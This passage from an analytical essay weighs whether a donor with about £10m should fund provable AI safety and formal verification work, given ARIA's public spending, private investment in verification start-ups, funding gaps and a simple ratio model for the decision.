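1. Public bodies already pay for the provable safety work she cares about.
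2. Their spending has lowered the value of the next pound in the field.
3. Other AI safety work is more neglected, so her money would do more good there.
4. She can find that other work and fund it well.

Public bodies fund only part of the field. ARIA has no tooling money left to allocate, and Ammann's call for cybersecurity teams excludes projects that only build tools. Teams that verify security-critical software can still apply, so donors who care mainly about secure software have the best reason to think the state is funding that work.

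Whether returns have fallen depends on what she would fund. In the earlier models, ARIA's spending cut the value of the next pound to 37% of its former level for the same kind of work, but roughly doubled it for work that uses ARIA's tools.

It is hard to judge from total funding whether a field is neglected. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that AI safety was underfunded partly because philanthropists gave $9bn to $15bn to limit climate risk in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. The same reasoning within AI safety would favour provable safety over testing. But a field may be small because the work is very hard or the idea is wrong, and we can't tell those cases from neglect by comparing budgets.

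Better evidence comes from funders who have seen the rejected proposals. In December 2024 a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that organisations Good Ventures would not support faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other organisations. Those affected included many think tanks outside the United States and most work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. The fund gave more than $19m in that round, against a target of $5m to $15m, and still could not fill every gap. This is the best support for leaving the field, although philanthropic budgets have since grown several times over.

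It is also weaker support than it looks, because agent foundations is closely related to provable safety. Ammann's programme funds Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, which belongs to the agent foundations tradition. A donor who leaves provable safety in search of neglected work could end up funding Kosoy's colleagues.

A donor of her size can easily find other work to fund. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, draws up lists of grants for them and introduces them to pooled funds. But if she follows its advice, she will be relying on the judgement of the field's largest funder, and Coefficient Giving itself says one reason for new donors to enter is to correct its blind spots.

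### Filling the gaps

The case for filling gaps has different premises:

1. Public money excludes some provable safety work that she can identify.
2. That work is valuable, partly because it makes what public money buys more useful.
3. Companies and investors will not pay for it.
4. Competent people would do it if she paid them.

The exclusions are fairly easy to check in ARIA's published documents, but it is harder to know what companies will pay for, because investors have put large sums into formal verification since late 2025.

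Companies have gone furthest in filling the gap that ARIA left when it dropped its machine-learning work. Axiom, which builds AI to check AI-written code, was valued at $1.6bn in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reported that Harmonic has extended its proof-writing model, Aristotle, from mathematics to ordinary programs and chip designs. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the laboratories pursuing the same goal. Inc. Russia describes a university team's AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had taken three specialists five months. A donor who paid to train another prover would be competing with these companies.

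The remaining gap is in specifications. Ammann cites a benchmark in which AI models wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But the models were given the specifications, so the scores do not measure whether AI can write good ones. The donor could pay for an open collection of carefully audited specifications. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies are eager for hard new training tasks, so they would probably use such a collection. Each company has little reason to build one for its rivals. The donor could also ask ARIA's former bidders for ideas, since ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals before it cancelled the award.

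Private money has only partly filled the gap in physical systems such as energy grids. Lanyon AI (2026) announced an AI system that writes simulations for aerospace and nuclear engineering, and claims that its code is guaranteed to match its formal specification. CNA reported that, according to the US fusion laboratory DIII-D, Aristotle took four hours to recreate some of the laboratory's reactor control software from a single research paper and a short prompt. Both claims come from interested parties and concern code. A proof that control software meets its specification does not show that the reactor stays stable, because a proof of stability also requires a model of the reactor.

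ARIA's cancelled round was meant for teams that would combine verified controllers with such models. Ammann looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature, so some grid operators and drug companies may eventually pay for such work themselves. A shared model of a national grid is a better use of the donor's money, because every operator and regulator would benefit and no single company would want to pay for it alone. The donor should be more careful with teams from ARIA's first round. According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA is considering extensions for teams that made exceptional progress, so those still looking for money in 2027 will mostly be the ones it judged less promising.

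Guarantees about AI systems themselves are the largest gap. At least four of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list bear on them, covering the verification of neural networks, the logic of verified machine learning, the certification of AI agents, and a kind of certificate suited to neural controllers. ARIA's first call implied at most about £350,000 per award for the first year, which would be about £1.4m for the four, or 2% of the programme. The cybersecurity call also covers the software that runs AI models, and seeks proofs that one customer cannot see another's data or that nobody can steal a model's weights. Those proofs would protect the model from people, but would not cover what the model itself does.

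Two start-ups come closer. Pramaana checks an AI model's answer against the rules of a domain such as tax law, and withholds the answer unless it can prove it correct, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). This resembles the "gatekeeper" that ARIA first planned, but it works only where somebody has written the rules down. Midas claims to cover more, applying formal verification to AI models, training data and reasoning, according to BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*, but the article mentions no theorem about how a model behaves. Neither company appears to be selling what Dalrymple and colleagues wanted, a bound on the harm an AI system can do in the world.

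There is no market for this work, so a grant would be additional, but it might not be valuable. Investors may be staying away because the problem is too hard, and few people know how to work on it. A donor could start with several small grants to theorists, then spend more if one of them proves something useful about a real system.

The funding gap for teams outside the UK is smaller than one might expect. ARIA normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in Britain, but it makes exceptions for uniquely qualified teams whose work would benefit the country, and it funds theorists in Pisa and Tallinn. A British team with a £3m project could also spend almost half of the money abroad. Verification start-ups in Palo Alto, Princeton and New York have found private investors. University theorists in those places have little to sell, so they are the most likely to get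 neither ARIA funding nor venture capital.

Independent assessment is the cheapest gap to fill. ARIA set aside £2m to £3m for a testing partner that attacks each team's software and reports its findings. The partner is independent of the teams but works under contract to ARIA and advises its staff. It will not judge whether ARIA was right to move £18m into tooling or whether the toolkit deserves public money after 2027, and no company would profit from doing so.

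Four specialists working half-time for six months could write such a review for £150,000, if each costs £150,000 a year full-time. Each funded team has to publish its specifications and proofs, so the reviewers could examine much of the work without ARIA's permission. Finding suitable reviewers would be harder than paying them, because ARIA funds many of the British academics who understand the subject. The donor would probably need to recruit from abroad. Before commissioning the review, the donor should check whether an official body is planning a similar one.

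### Theorem

Theorem shows what can happen when a philanthropist fills a gap before investors notice it. Coefficient Giving supported it as a research nonprofit, though the funder's account doesn't give the size or date of the grant. Theorem then became a company and in 2025 joined Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups. In January 2026, when it had four employees, it raised $6m from investors led by the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, as VentureBeat reported.

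By October 2026 Theorem was working with Anthropic. The two used Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A philanthropist might have expected to pay for this work, since it benefits anyone who uses those libraries, but an AI company's resources made it possible.

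Theorem would probably have found investors without Coefficient Giving's grant, so the grant probably shouldn't be credited with the $6m they invested. Its co-founder Jason Gross had earned a doctorate at MIT for verified cryptographic code that now protects much of the web's traffic, and investors have backed several other verification companies that seem to have received no philanthropic grants. More plausibly, the grant let the founders start earlier and concentrate on checking AI-written software, when they might otherwise have joined a company working on mathematics.

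Becoming a company also changed the work. Theorem's customers include AI laboratories and chip designers. One customer put 16,000 lines of its AI-written code into use without reading them, relying on a specification of a few hundred lines and an automated check that the code met it. Theorem also spends more effort on the most important parts of a program, because checking everything would cost too much. That is sensible for a business, but a customer who needs a fast and reliable program may accept a weaker guarantee than a safety funder would want.

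A grant to Theorem today would mostly free its investors' money. If there is a 90% chance that investors would have paid, and they would spend the freed money on something with no safety value, the grant keeps a tenth of its value. A donor who wants to repeat the success should look for researchers who have no customers yet. She could also copy ARIA, which makes its cybersecurity teams publish their proofs and can take over the commercial rights if a team does nothing to deploy its system within a year of finishing.

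Investment and philanthropy can also come from the same person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, and his investment firm co-led the first funding round of Sequent, a London verification company (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Sequent's first paying customer was Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2023 attackers had exploited a compiler bug to take more than $60m from Curve and other projects. Donors can leave it to investors to fund the verification of software when a bug would cost its owner that much.

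### Adding

A donor could also support the same kinds of work as ARIA, on the following grounds:

1. The field is small compared with the good it could do.
2. More money would buy more research.
3. The government can withdraw its money, so the field needs other funders.

Ammann's call puts the potential value of robust defences against purely technical cyberattacks at a trillion pounds a year or more. The figure is based on a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5tn in 2020, and on the assumptions that the cost has kept growing and that attacks on code cause 30% to 40% of it. Even if the figure is roughly right, it is the value of solving the whole problem. On that basis the donor's £10m would pay for itself if it brought the solution forward by about five minutes, but so would almost any other grant in the field, so the estimate can't help her choose between them.

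Parts of the field are also no longer small. Kim (2026) reported in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that &Truth, a company co-founded by Clark Barrett of Stanford University, raised $70m in October 2026. The company did not name its investors but described them as leaders in AI safety and venture capital. This round and the latest reported rounds of seven other companies total about $446m, more than five times the budget of Safeguarded AI.

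| Company | Round | What it aims to verify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom | $200m | AI-written code | SiliconANGLE |
| Harmonic | $120m | Mathematics, software and chip designs | CNA |
| &Truth | $70m | Software in any programming language | Kim |
| Pramaana | $27m | AI answers in regulated fields | SiliconANGLE |
| Lanyon AI | $10.6m | Scientific and engineering code | Lanyon AI |
| Midas | $10m | AI outputs, data and reasoning | BetaNews |
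| Theorem | $6m | AI-written code | VentureBeat |
| Sequent | $2.2m | Software safety rules, starting with finance | Dina |

Some of this money will go to mathematics or sales, so the total overstates what companies will spend on verification research. It still undermines the claim that software verification is short of money. &Truth plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software, which makes it a little more likely that free tools would exist without ARIA. Money is still short for guarantees about AI systems and for models of physical systems, which most of these companies are not attempting.

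More money can buy more research even when specialists are scarce, because much of a verification project's budget now goes on computing. ARIA expects its teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week sprint, or up to £1.4m over seven sprints, nearly half the budget of a £3m project. A second donor could therefore double a team's computing budget without hiring anyone away from another team. Founding a new team would achieve less, because it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies in the table. Sequent's co-founder Ramana Kumar was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and the researcher behind the Signal proof joined &Truth in August.

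Public and private funding can both stop. ARIA cancelled two sets of grants in under a year, and its programme ends in 2027. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of AI safety work by the end of 2024, and investors will leave if customers don't pay. Having several funders protects a team only if they are unlikely to leave at the same time. The risk that ARIA's funding will stop is also a reason to keep some of the £10m for 2028, when the field might need it, and only a weak reason to fund another cybersecurity project now.

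### What funders and sceptics think

Few funders have stated a view on provable safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving lists its support for Theorem among examples of successful philanthropy, and has written that new AI capabilities are useful for scaling up formal verification. Both statements concern software. Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include safety specifications for AI, controls built into hardware, and speed limits and off-switches for AI development. Specifications are one of the three parts of a guarantee, so a team writing them could reasonably apply, but the list does not show how he would rank specifications against the other priorities.

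Most of the sceptics who have spoken publicly about the recent investment are practitioners. Will Wilson runs Antithesis, a software-testing company that has spent millions of dollars on formal verification. He told Inc. Russia that proofs cannot protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes, and that his company's tests had found further faults in code it had already verified. He sells testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but his account fits the general point that a proof covers only what its specification and model describe. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, expects verification to be an important but incomplete defence against cyberattacks.

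These objections all concern software, where specifications are easiest to write. They are stronger for guarantees about AI systems, whose specifications have to describe harm in the world. They suggest spending money on specifications and on checking the assumptions behind proofs, rather than withholding it from the field. ARIA's dropped work left a gap in the same areas.

A more radical sceptic believes that nobody will ever model the world well enough for a proof about an AI system to mean much. If she is right, such proofs would be a poor use of money however much ARIA spends on them, and the donor should leave that part of the field. Public funding has no bearing on whether she is right, so the donor has to decide that from the technical arguments.

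### One ratio

The donor can put these considerations into a single ratio:

R = v × k / a

Here v is the value of the next pound in her chosen use, now that public money has arrived, and k is the share of that value that remains after other funders react, which was 1 − f(1 − u) in the earlier calculation. The value of her best alternative is a. Both v and a are measured relative to the value of a pound in the chosen use before ARIA's programme began, so a = 1 means she would have been indifferent between the two then. She should fund the provable safety project if R is above 1.

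If her project duplicates ARIA's work and another funder might have paid for it, v is 0.37 and k is 0.64, so R is about 0.24. If the project relies on ARIA's tools and nobody else would have paid for it, v is about 2.1 and k is 1, so R is about 2.1. The table covers other combinations and other alternatives.

| Project | k | R if a = 0.5 | R if a = 1 | R if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates ARIA's work | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
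| Duplicates ARIA's work | 1 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Relies on ARIA's tools | 0.64 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| Relies on ARIA's tools | 1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.03 |

All of these inputs are illustrative. When a is 0.5 or 1, the decision depends entirely on whether the project duplicates ARIA's work or relies on its tools, and changing k from 0.64 to 1 never reverses it. A project that duplicates ARIA's work is worth funding only if a is below 0.37, even when nobody else would have paid for it. That could happen if growing budgets have lowered the value of other safety work far enough and have not also flowed into provable safety.

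Doubt about the field raises *a*. If sceptics persuade the donor that provable safety is worth half as much as she thought, her alternative becomes twice as valuable in comparison, so *a* rises from 1 to 2. Only the most favourable project in the table then passes, and by a narrow margin.

In practice, k tends to fall as v rises, although the table treats them as independent. Cheaper proofs make verified software more valuable, which also attracts investors. If there is an 80% chance that ARIA or an investor would pay for a cybersecurity team, k falls to 0.28 and R to about 0.58, even though ARIA's tools have doubled the value of the work. With a = 1, the donor should fund such a team only if that chance is below about 57%.

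Her room for error is much smaller if ARIA's tools matter less than the model assumes. In the earlier calculation, v fell from 2.1 to about 1.06 once the proof tools that engineers built before ARIA were counted. At that value, the chance that someone else would pay has to be below about 6%, and a cybersecurity team that can apply to ARIA is unlikely to meet that condition.

Some of the gaps, including most guarantees about AI systems, get very little public money. In those gaps v is close to 1, and so is k if no one else would pay, so R is about 1/a. ARIA's £59m then doesn't affect the decision, and the donor only has to compare the work with her best alternative.
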